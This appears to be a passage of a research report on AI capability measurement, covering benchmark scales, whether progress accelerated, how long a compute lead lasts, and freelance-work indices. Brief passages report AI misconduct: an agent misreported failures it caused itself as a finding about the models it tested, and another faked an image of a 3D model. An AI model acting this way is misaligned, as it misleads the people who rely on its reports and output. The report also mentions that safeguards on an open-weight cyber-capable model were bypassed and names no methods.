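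Lewis raises the comparison with thermometers himself and thinks AI is a harder case. The liquids in thermometers expanded almost in proportion to one another, whereas one AI measure can rise in a straight line while another rises exponentially. Freezing and boiling water gave fixed points that did not depend on the thermometer makers, but benchmark designers keep adjusting their tests to the models. The comparison is therefore a good reason to keep looking for a theory of capability, but it does not justify trusting the intervals on today's charts.

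Many questions about AI capability can be answered without meaningful intervals because they need only an order or a threshold. Examples are which of two models is better, whether any system can yet do a particular job, and how many months one developer trails another. Measuring that lag in months requires only that two models be at the same level. Measuring diminishing returns does require intervals, but anyone who specifies an output, such as games won or software bugs fixed, can use its units. Lewis recommends making questions specific in this way, and prefers economic measures for the broadest ones.

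His reductio also depends on comparing intervals, because it works only if the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was obviously smaller than all the progress before it. Lewis accepts this. He thinks people can roughly order differences as well as levels, as when they judge that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Such judgements rule out the more extreme transformations, but they are too coarse to settle whether one year's progress was 20% faster than another's.

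An outside anchor could narrow the choice of scale further. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, rescaled test scores by how much education children went on to complete. After they corrected for measurement error, the Black-White gap, which had seemed to grow rapidly, was large from the start and roughly constant. But using an anchor also involves a choice. Bond and Lang note of similar work that tying scores to wages gives one scale and tying them to the logarithm of wages gives another, and that choosing between them is a judgement about what matters.

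## Whether progress sped up in 2024 or the scales bent

The leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year until the spring of 2024, and by about 15 points a year after that. Either AI began to improve almost twice as fast, or the tests behind the index changed in a way that stretched the later part of the scale. The growth rate of METR's time horizons also increased in 2024, which could confirm the speed-up or mean that both measures have the same flaw.

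### A break in April 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. The index normally starts in 2023, so the researchers relaxed its entry rules to include older models with as few as three benchmark results. They kept only the 17 models that set a new record and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break date. They tried 5,000 possible dates, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The fitted slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85.

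Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the researchers compared the fits using AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The odds in favour of two lines were 13.5 to 1 under AIC and 5.7 to 1 under BIC. With so few data points, those odds are weaker than they sound. The usual small-sample correction cuts the AIC odds to about 4 to 1.

Resampling the data gave 90% intervals of 6 to 11 points a year before the break and 13 to 18 after it. The interval for the ratio of the two rates was 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the break was March 2023 to August 2024. The evidence for some speed-up is therefore fairly good, but the size and timing of the speed-up are uncertain. Epoch AI did not test a smoothly accelerating curve against the two lines. Ho and colleagues also assume a single break in their own test for accelerations, but they note that real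 accelerations may be more gradual.

The same method applied to METR's time horizons gives a 40% acceleration in October 2024. The 40% is the increase in the growth rate of the horizon's logarithm, so a horizon that had doubled every seven months would now double every five.

### A jump as well as a bend

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, are the obvious candidate for a real cause. But the first two, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break and after the end of its 90% interval.

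The fitting method can explain the mismatch. The two lines have to meet, so if scores suddenly jumped, the fit could only approximate the jump by starting the steeper line early. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on each of four capability measures, then tested how well each curve predicted scores up to six months ahead. On the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and a mathematics index, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted scores best. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the exact growth rate is still uncertain.

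By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that scores were rising by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. On its fitted lines, reasoning models were already 4.7 points ahead when the first ones appeared in September 2024, a lead equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The two lines cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards. A fit that allowed no jump would therefore put the break in early 2024 even if nothing had changed until September.

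One pair of models comes close to a controlled experiment. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a non-reasoning model, in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on it, less than a month later. R1 took about 18% more total training compute and scored 139.7 on the index, against 133.1 for V3. At the rate non-reasoning models were improving, that gap would take about a year. The available benchmarks barely changed between the two releases, so new tests probably don't explain the gap. The comparison is evidence of a real jump in capability, at least on the kinds of task in the index, but one pair of models isn't enough to show that the yearly rate of progress changed.

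*METR Time Horizons*, the forum post that predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, offers a reason for the faster rate. Reinforcement learning at first used only a small part of developers' computing budgets, so for a while they could expand it much faster than their total spending. After two years, doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would leave horizons about ten times as long as the slower rate would.

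"Reasoning" is also a loose label for several changes. Epoch AI points out that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written-out reasoning within the same few months, so the trend lines cannot show how much each contributed.

### How new tests could produce the same curve

Many new benchmarks also appeared from 2024, most of them in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. As these came to dominate the upper part of the index, reasoning skill counted for more of a model's "general" score. Reasoning models would then rise faster on the index than in general ability, and the trend line would have steepened even if overall progress had been steady.

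The fitted slopes are consistent with this. They are about 1.5 times as steep for benchmarks released since 2024 as for older ones, as expected if test designers and developers were concentrating on the same skills. Steeper slopes should not distort the index by themselves, because the formula estimates a slope for each benchmark. But the fit includes a penalty that holds the slopes down, and without it the newer benchmarks' slopes are about twice as steep as the older ones'. If that larger figure is right, the index overstates recent gains by about a third relative to earlier ones. By a rough estimate, correcting for this would reduce the speed-up from 1.85-fold to 1.4-fold, removing about half of the acceleration.

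METR's suite also combines different kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter are single actions, while most of the rest need many actions in sequence. Suppose one model gets each action right 95% of the time and another 99%. On a single action they differ by 4 percentage points. On a task of 30 independent actions, their success rates are 21% and 74%. The gap in log-odds also grows, from 1.65 to 2.34, so the longer task separates the models more sharply. A steady improvement in accuracy per action would therefore raise the suite score slowly at first, and faster once models had mastered the single actions. The leading models' total score does start to rise faster at about that point.

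METR's formula does not correct for the join, because it fits one slope to each model across all the tasks. Editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed lowers its time horizon by about 25%, when a better record should raise it. The failures on short tasks had made the fitted curve shallow. Without them the curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length. One slope doesn't suit both kinds of task, though this doesn't show how much of the 2024 bend comes from the join.

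The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is a less likely explanation for the speed-up. In METR's figures, the longest horizon rose from 5 minutes in March 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024, so any boost from the flat stretch would have come before METR's break.

If both measures became more sensitive just as reasoning models arrived, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

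### The mathematics index and WeirdML

Epoch AI's mathematics index, built from results on individual questions in several tests, including FrontierMath and MATH Level 5, also bends. All its questions are mathematical, so a shift in the mix of subjects can't explain the bend, but newer tests that separate models more sharply still could. MATH Level 5, an older set of competition problems, is the only one of the main tests released before 2024, and its discrimination is 30 to 40% lower than that of the others. By eye, the bend also looks smaller than in the general index, as it should if its size depends on the contrast between old and new tests.

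WeirdML V2, the fourth measure, shows no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Because it is one test, its trend doesn't depend on joining old benchmarks to new ones. Low discrimination can't have hidden an acceleration, because a constant slope shrinks early and late gains by the same proportion. We would expect this result if the tests had caused the acceleration in the other measures.

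Epoch AI's alternative explanation is that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks like those in WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The data also include only about one year of scores from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

Both theories can therefore account for the results so far, but they make different predictions about others:

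| Evidence | If AI sped up | If the tests caused the bend |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new models on one fixed suite with uniform discrimination | The trend still bends | The trend is straight |
| Size of the bend in different subjects | Largest where developers used reinforcement learning most | Largest where new tests are much sharper than old ones |
| Reasoning and non-reasoning versions of one model on older tests | A clear gap | A small gap |
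| Later years | Growth slows if the boost from reinforcement learning runs out | The trend bends again when the mix of tests changes |

On present evidence, the most likely answer is that both happened. The DeepSeek pair is hard to explain without a real jump, but the differences in discrimination give good reason to doubt that the pace of progress nearly doubled.

The fixed suite would be the best test, but it would have to cover a very wide range of difficulty. The index's leading score has risen by 48 points since GPT-4, while even WeirdML separates models well over only about 35 points. Researchers would need many questions, from very easy to very hard, each with similar discrimination. They would also have to test old models before developers withdraw them.

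The suite should include work that a computer can't easily mark. The three measures that show a speed-up draw mostly on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### Scores up to December 2026

Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, fitted to data up to 1 September 2026, gives about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. GPT-6 Astra's 169 was well inside that interval. Claude Fable 5.2's 174, which Bogaart and colleagues reported in November, was at its upper edge.

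The record was 162.5 in June, so it rose 11.5 points in five months, about twice the pace of the trend. That pace depends heavily on the last score. Epoch's November change of method is too small to explain much of it. Fable 5.2 could be the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump like the one in 2024, and scores from later models are needed to tell which.

METR's November doubling time of about 3.6 months shows no sign yet of the slowdown that the forum post predicted, but the 80% horizon may show one. In a comment on *METR Time Horizons* early in the year, a reader observed that the 80% horizon had stagnated after GPT-4, risen quickly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier pace after o3, which is consistent with a temporary boost.

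### The slope as a warning sign

Developers watch these slopes because AI systems that speed up AI research should make capabilities rise faster. Under Anthropic's safety policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated research. Anthropic tests for the second condition by looking for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

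Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview introduced a version of Epoch's index to test whether progress was speeding up. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The company takes the best result for each Claude model and keeps only the models that set a new record. It then picks a break point, fits a straight line on each side and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean capability was rising twice as fast after the break point as before it.

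With the break at each of the three preceding models in turn, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. Anthropic accepted that its trajectory had bent upwards but gave four reasons for not attributing a doubling to AI:

- The staff involved said that human researchers had made the advances without much help from AI.
- The slope reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, which earlier and weaker models would have assisted, and so says nothing about the new model's effect on research.
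- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power for experiments, and the company put the effect on overall progress below twofold.
- Early reports of major discoveries by the model turned out, on inspection, to be smaller or different from what staff had first thought.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but outsiders can't check them because the company keeps the details of the research secret, though it gave external reviewers more information.

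Anthropic's figures, quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, put the earlier trend at 13.6 points a year, based on eight models. Of the next models, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead, while Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above it. In June, Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3, 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview two months earlier and almost exactly the gain expected at the old rate. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the trend line upwards without making it steeper, because a self-reinforcing acceleration should have put Mythos 5 further above the trend.

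This interpretation is reasonable, but the test is weak. At twice the old rate, the score would have risen by about 4.5 points in two months instead of 2.4. The 95% intervals for the two models are 7 and 8 points wide, which is too wide to distinguish the two rates reliably. METR also tested Mythos 5 and found results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

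Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites outside estimates that placed Mythos Preview on Epoch's public trend. These estimates aren't an independent check, because they are Anthropic's own scores converted to the public scale.

Anthropic's greatest uncertainty about the method is the choice of benchmarks. Most of its benchmarks are too easy for its best models, and a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. To check this, Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models, and refitted the index using only the data available at each past release. The upward bend remained, but its size varied significantly. There could also be an error in the opposite direction from 2024 if new tests were less sensitive than the old ones and the fit did not fully allow for it, because a real acceleration could then look like steady progress.

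A threshold of 2 also assumes that the scale has equal intervals. Under the rule that 5 index points equal one doubling of the time horizon, steady growth of 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings a year. If the same progress were plotted in hours, its slope would be about seven times as steep each year as the year before, so every year would count as an acceleration.

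## Whether a lead in compute lasts: bounded and unbounded measures

The choice of scale also determines whether a developer that keeps spending exponentially more than its rivals stays ahead of them. In 2025 three researchers at MIT argued that its lead would eventually vanish. A year later, they and two colleagues proved that this happens only on some measures of capability.

Both papers compare a leader, whose spending on training grows exponentially, with a follower whose budget never changes. The follower still improves, because cheaper chips and better algorithms raise the effective compute that a fixed budget buys.

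### Why the gap in loss closes

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make this comparison for prediction loss, taking the part above its floor to be A · C^(−α), as in the Chinchilla law. Let s be the yearly growth in effective compute that everyone gets, and g the yearly growth in the leader's spending. If both developers start with compute C₀, the gap in loss after t years is

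A · C₀^(−α) · (s^(−αt) − (sg)^(−αt))

The first term in the bracket is the follower's and the second is the leader's. At the start both equal 1, so there is no gap. The leader's term shrinks faster, which opens one. Once the leader's term is near zero it has little further to fall, while the follower's keeps shrinking, and the gap closes. The peak comes at

t = ln(ln(sg) / ln(s)) / (α · ln g)

Gundlach and colleagues assume that each year hardware improves 1.4-fold, algorithms improve 2.8-fold (so s is about 3.9), and the leader's spending grows 3.57-fold. With α at 0.155, the gap in loss peaks after 3.3 years. If both developers start with $1,000, each begins with a loss 0.85 above the floor. At the peak, the leader spends 70 times as much as the follower and its loss is 0.20 lower. After ten years, it spends about 340,000 times as much, but its loss is only 0.09 lower.

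The starting budget doesn't affect when the gap peaks, but the exponent does. With the smaller exponent from OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, the gap would keep widening for about ten years.

People who only run models catch up faster than people who train them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the size of model one can run at a fixed price per token grows ninefold a year. A model ten times as large takes 100 times the training compute when model size and training data are in the best proportion, so the training compute behind the model one can afford to run would grow about 81-fold a year. The gap between the model a user can run and the best model disappears once the user can afford to run the best one.

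A small gap in loss can still be a real difference. The paper calculates how much text an ideal observer, who sees the probabilities that two models give to each token, would need to tell which model predicts better with a 5% risk of error. The number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, which gives 13 tokens when the gap is largest and 30 after ten years. After 20 years the gap is only 0.012, but about 220 tokens, a long paragraph, are still enough.

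### Meek and mighty measures

Fogelson and colleagues extend the argument to any measure that changes smoothly with effective compute and never falls as compute rises. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between two developers with exponentially growing compute always shrinks to zero, however different their growth rates, and "mighty" otherwise.

Every measure with an upper limit is meek, meaning that the gap between the leader's score and the follower's shrinks to zero. Each developer's score can only rise and cannot pass the limit, so it must approach some value. The follower eventually has any amount of compute that the leader once had, so it eventually reaches any score the leader once had. Both scores must therefore approach the same value.

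A measure without an upper limit can be meek too, but only if it rises extraordinarily slowly. The dividing line is log log C. Suppose the leader's compute is bᵗ and the follower's is aᵗ. Taking logarithms gives t · ln b and t · ln a, which move apart. Taking logarithms again gives

ln t + ln(ln b) and ln t + ln(ln a)

The ln t cancels, so the gap is ln(ln b / ln a) at every date. A different starting amount of compute changes the gap at first but not in the long run.

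On an axis marked in log log C, then, the two developers stay a constant distance apart. Their gap on another measure P equals that distance times the average slope of P between them. The gap lasts if the slope settles at a positive value or keeps growing, but shrinks to zero if the slope does, in which case P grows more slowly than log log C. The theorem requires that the slope eventually move in only one direction, which rules out measures that rise in ever rarer bursts.

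Few useful measures without a ceiling grow that slowly. As compute goes from a thousand operations to 10^26, ln ln C rises only from 1.9 to 4.1. Nines of reliability, time horizons and Elo ratings in games far from perfect play all grow faster, so they count as mighty. In practice, the classification nearly always depends on whether the measure has a ceiling.

The result does not depend on exponential growth. If compute grew only as a power of time, the developers would pass through the same pairs of positions more slowly, so every meek measure would remain meek.

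### Tenfold against threefold growth

Suppose the leader and the follower start with the same effective compute, and the leader's grows tenfold a year while the follower's grows threefold. The scores below come from the accuracy formula used earlier, exp(−4 · C^(−0.154)), where C is effective compute as a multiple of the starting amount. The first model scores 1.8% on this test.

| Year | Ratio of compute | Gap in ln C | Gap in ln ln C | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points |
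|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.74 | 6% | 3% | 3 |
| 5 | 412 | 6.0 | 0.74 | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| 10 | 169,000 | 12.0 | 0.74 | 89% | 48% | 41 |
| 20 | 29 billion | 24.1 | 0.74 | 99.7% | 87% | 12 |
| 30 | 5 × 10^15 | 36.1 | 0.74 | 99.99% | 97.5% | 2.5 |

The gap in ln C grows without limit, while the gap in ln ln C stays at ln(ln 10 / ln 3), or 0.74. The gap in scores peaks at about 44 points in year 8 and then falls toward zero.

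Counting failures instead of successes reverses the last result. The follower fails 5 times as often as the leader in year 10, 38 times as often in year 20 and more than 250 times as often in year 30. A customer who loses a lot from each failure would see the lead grow throughout.

The follower's lag in time also grows, whichever scale is used. In year 10 the follower has as much effective compute as the leader had in year 4.8, and it always takes 2.1 times as long as the leader to reach any given level.

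### One METR trend, two conclusions

Fogelson and colleagues show the same split with METR's data. They start a leader and a follower at GPT-4 in March 2023 and assume the leader's 50% time horizon doubles every seven months. The follower moves along the same trend at 55% of the leader's speed, a figure they derive from estimates of hardware progress, algorithmic progress and spending.

The gap grows exponentially when plotted as a time horizon. By 2040 it exceeds 5,000 years of human work, which is far too long to mean much as a task length. If the gap is plotted as the difference in success rates on tasks of a fixed length, it rises and then falls. By their formula, it peaks at about 10 percentage points in early 2025 for four-minute tasks, 34 points in autumn 2026 for one-hour tasks and 47 points around the start of 2028 for four-hour tasks.

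The gap peaks later and higher on longer tasks. Extending the calculation to 40-hour tasks gives a peak of about 65 points in 2030. So the gap closes on every fixed task, but at any date the leader is far ahead on some longer task. The researchers call the curves stylised estimates, not forecasts, and METR's recent doubling times are much shorter than seven months.

### Thresholds, contests and open-ended output

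Sometimes a system only needs to reach a fixed level. Beating the world chess champion used to take a supercomputer, and as Fogelson and colleagues point out, any budget smartphone can now do it. Someone who only wants to beat human players gains nothing from a stronger program.

The extra compute matters again if the phone plays the best program on a large computer. In most games, playing strength grows roughly as compute to the power 0.6. At that rate, the leader in the tenfold and threefold example would win two-thirds of its games against the follower after one year and 97% after five, while both would beat every human. Such a lead lasts only while there is room to play better. When a prize goes entirely to the winner, such as a contract for the best model, a developer with even a tiny lead takes all of it. Fogelson and colleagues' theorems don't cover such prizes, because the outcome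 depends on several developers' capabilities at once.

Open-ended output, such as software written or research done, has no obvious ceiling. If more capable models keep producing more of it, the leader's advantage can grow indefinitely. The leader could also produce more without a better model, because a developer with a thousand times the computing power can run about a thousand times as many copies of the same system. The theorems cover only how well a model performs, and the economics of running more copies is left for later work.

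Many dangerous abilities resemble thresholds. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported strong abilities of this kind in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Anyone can download its trained parameters, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry found that GLM-5.3 could develop a working attack on a recent version of a major web browser with about $1,000 of computing.

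The harm from such an ability depends partly on how fast defenders improve relative to attackers. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A head start of a few months can therefore be valuable even if everyone eventually gets the ability. The number of targets an attacker can reach has no fixed limit either, so an attacker with more compute can still do more damage after passing the threshold.

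### Compute controls and concentrated power

Export controls on chips slow a rival's growth in compute. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that controls can delay a rival from reaching a threshold ability but cannot prevent it, provided the rival's effective compute keeps growing exponentially.

The delay can be long. In the example, the leader gains an ability that needs 100,000 times the starting compute in year 5, and the follower gains it halfway through year 10. If controls cut the follower's compute growth from threefold a year to twofold, the follower gains it in year 17. For contests and open-ended output, the same controls could preserve a lasting lead.

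Rules that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute weaken as algorithms improve. Gundlach and colleagues mention thresholds of 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in the United States. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to look at data, algorithms and research breakthroughs as well as compute.

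They also describe a "governance window", the period when only a few organisations have the most capable models. During this period, regulators have fewer developers to supervise, and trusted organisations can test safeguards before the capabilities spread. But a small group can also accumulate power. If the valuable uses of AI are open-ended, the window may never close, and the companies or states that can afford the most compute could keep deciding who gets access and on what terms.

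If the gap does close, many developers will have models about as capable as the best. Whether that is safer depends on the threat. If one badly aligned system could cause a catastrophe, having more developers with such models raises the risk. If well-behaved systems can jointly defend against bad ones, wide access may help.

A company that outspends its rivals on compute gains a temporary advantage on a capped measure but can gain a lasting one on an uncapped measure. The commercial argument for spending therefore depends on which kind of measure reflects what customers pay for, an economic question that can't be settled by the theorems.

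### How far behind the followers are

Comparisons of open-weight and closed models seem to offer a direct test of whether a lead lasts. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models were three months, or about 7 points, behind on its index. For the first months of 2026, it put the lag at four months and 8 points.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. Several major open models released from 2024 to 2026 were two to six months behind, with no clear trend. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

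These lags are too short and too steady to be those of a developer on a fixed budget. At the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues use, a developer whose budget hadn't changed since GPT-4's release would now be about 20 months behind. The leading open developers have presumably increased their spending, and some may have trained on the outputs of stronger models, so their record isn't a test of the convergence theorems.

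A closing gap on a benchmark can be misleading. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared models on the benchmarks of each era. Llama 2 scored 39.9 on a combined scale, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models later closed that gap. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had also almost matched GPT-4o, at 94.1 against 95.5. Each time, the best closed models moved on to harder tasks.

When measured in time horizons, a steady lag can mean a widening gap in hours. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed models, whose horizons are 1.74 times as long. If that ratio held, the gap would be about 5 hours when the best closed model had a 12-hour horizon, and 43 hours when it had a 100-hour one. The report also finds that open models' horizons double faster, every 3.9 months against 5.5. If those rates held, open models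 would catch up in under a year, but Epoch AI's index shows the lag widening slightly.

The lag also varies by subject. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity tests, a longer lag than open models have on the general index.

Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. This is consistent with export controls causing a delay, but we can't tell from it how large the lag would have been without them. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag may reach nine months as chip controls combine with a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger one's outputs.

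### Shared progress and continued spending

The follower catches up only because it shares in general progress. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that shared advances reduced the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, by a factor of 7.5. Some companies were up to 61 times as efficient as typical small developers, so part of the progress was not shared.

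For major developers, the compute needed to reach a low fixed score on the test fell 50-fold. But the amount of compute used at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold and accounted for 80 to 90% of the best models' performance. Mertens and colleagues calculated that share in log-odds, so it also depends on the choice of scale.

Small developers may benefit less from new algorithms than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates from experiments with small models and concludes that the largest gains came from methods that work better at larger scale. At the scale of leading models in 2023, algorithms had become about 3,400 times as efficient over a decade. For training runs of 10^16 operations, the gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware.

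Suppose, as an extreme case, that the follower in Gundlach and colleagues' model gets better hardware but no benefit from better algorithms. Its gap in loss peaks at 0.55 instead of 0.20, after nearly six years instead of 3.3. From then on, its loss above the floor halves every 13 years instead of every three. The theorem still holds because the follower's compute still grows exponentially, but the leader stays far ahead for decades. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a harsher case, where better algorithms bring no further gain until a developer has enough compute to use them. A follower whose compute stopped growing would then stop improving, and the gap need not close.

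The leader's spending cannot grow exponentially forever either. In the example that starts with $1,000, its budget would pass $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output, after 20 years. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. If the leader's budget levelled off, the ratio of the two developers' compute would stop growing, and so would the gap in log compute. The gap in task horizons, measured in hours, could still widen, because if both horizons keep growing and their ratio stays constant, the difference between them grows. Gundlach and colleagues find that halting the growth in spending after five years hardly changes the gap in loss, because by then extra compute lowers the leader's loss very little.

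A slowdown might not help the follower. If developers discover and exploit better algorithms mainly by training larger models, slower growth at the frontier would also slow the algorithmic progress that the follower depends on.

The theorems describe only the limit, and Fogelson and colleagues warn that the leader may pull further ahead for a long time first. On the capped test in the table, the gap widens for eight years and is still 12 points after 20 years. A company or government could use a lead that long to gain customers, revenue or military power that it keeps after the scores converge.

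## Which scale predicts what AI systems do in the world

Customers pay for finished work, so a higher Elo rating or ability score is of no use to them by itself. But a scale can still be useful, even if equal differences on it haven't been shown to represent equal differences in ability, if it predicts separately measured results such as whether an employer would accept the work, how much time it saves, or what it earns.

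### An employer's standard

In February 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho, first author of the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, tried to get AI agents to do his job, but they failed every task. To justify the experiment, he argued in an Epoch AI publication that benchmarks all run into the same bottlenecks, so researchers should also take tasks that people do regularly and keep checking how well AI does them.

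*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports a larger test, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, its own workspace and Google account, and one unaided attempt at each task (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October). Hong and colleagues graded the results against the standards Epoch applies to its staff, so 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%.

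The models may have met mainly the easier requirements, so that score does not mean AI is two-thirds of the way to doing the job. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or asked for changes. The researchers had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

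Hong reported on six newer models on 17 November. Again, none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level at the top of Epoch's index.

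A gap of 17 points on so few tasks is uncertain. If the difference between two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, its average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. The choice of tasks also matters. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, using 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, biology and trading. They left out industries such as government and real estate because many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. So two tests of professional work give different rankings for two models that the index rates as equal. The tie may be a fair average, but an employer can't use it to choose between the models.

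### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Its 240 projects are real freelance commissions, such as product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI result with the one a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

The best agent managed 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort. These rates correspond to about 6, 38 and 99 projects. Whether progress sped up between the two periods depends on how one counts it:

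| Period | Percentage points per month | Log-odds per month | Growth in completed projects per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to June 2026 | 1.7 | 0.25 | 26% |
| June to November 2026 | 5.1 | 0.26 | 21% |

Progress accelerated when measured in points, held steady in log-odds and slowed in percentage growth. The automation rate is an outcome clients care about, but it is bounded, so it will not show how far an AI system surpasses the professionals.

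Some of the rise came from better setups. For the 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticized the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5.

The center also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge. It calibrated the judge on four earlier models, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3%, and then applied it to two new ones. The AI judge put the automation rate at 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, while human judges put it at 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a crude 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly but greatly exaggerated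 the gap between old and new ones, so its scores were useful only as an ordinal scale.

The projects also provide a test of time horizons, because the professionals recorded how long each one took. Models did not succeed less often on projects that took people longer, and if anything they succeeded slightly more often. They finished some artwork and programming that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. A time horizon fitted to these projects would therefore mean little. METR's horizon may still rank models correctly for freelance work, but its length in hours doesn't show which projects they can complete.

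Epoch's index can be compared with both kinds of work:

| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's work tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 15.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | – | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | about 21% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | about 21% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | – | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% | 82% |

The index puts the models in roughly the right order for freelance work, and two models with equal scores have almost equal automation rates. The size of the gaps between models matches less well. From Fable 5 to GPT-6 Astra, the index rises by about 7 points and the automation rate by 5 percentage points, while from Astra to Fable 5.2 the index rises by 5 points and the automation rate by 20. Converting the automation rates to log-odds reduces the mismatch but does not remove it, since the two gains become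 0.35 and 0.97. On Epoch's own tasks, the newer version of Astra scored no higher than the older one. With so few models, these comparisons show only that equal steps on the index need not bring equal gains in usable work.

### How much faster people work

Most work done with AI still involves a person. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026) argues for randomized trials because comparing AI systems with each other often doesn't show how they affect the people who use them.

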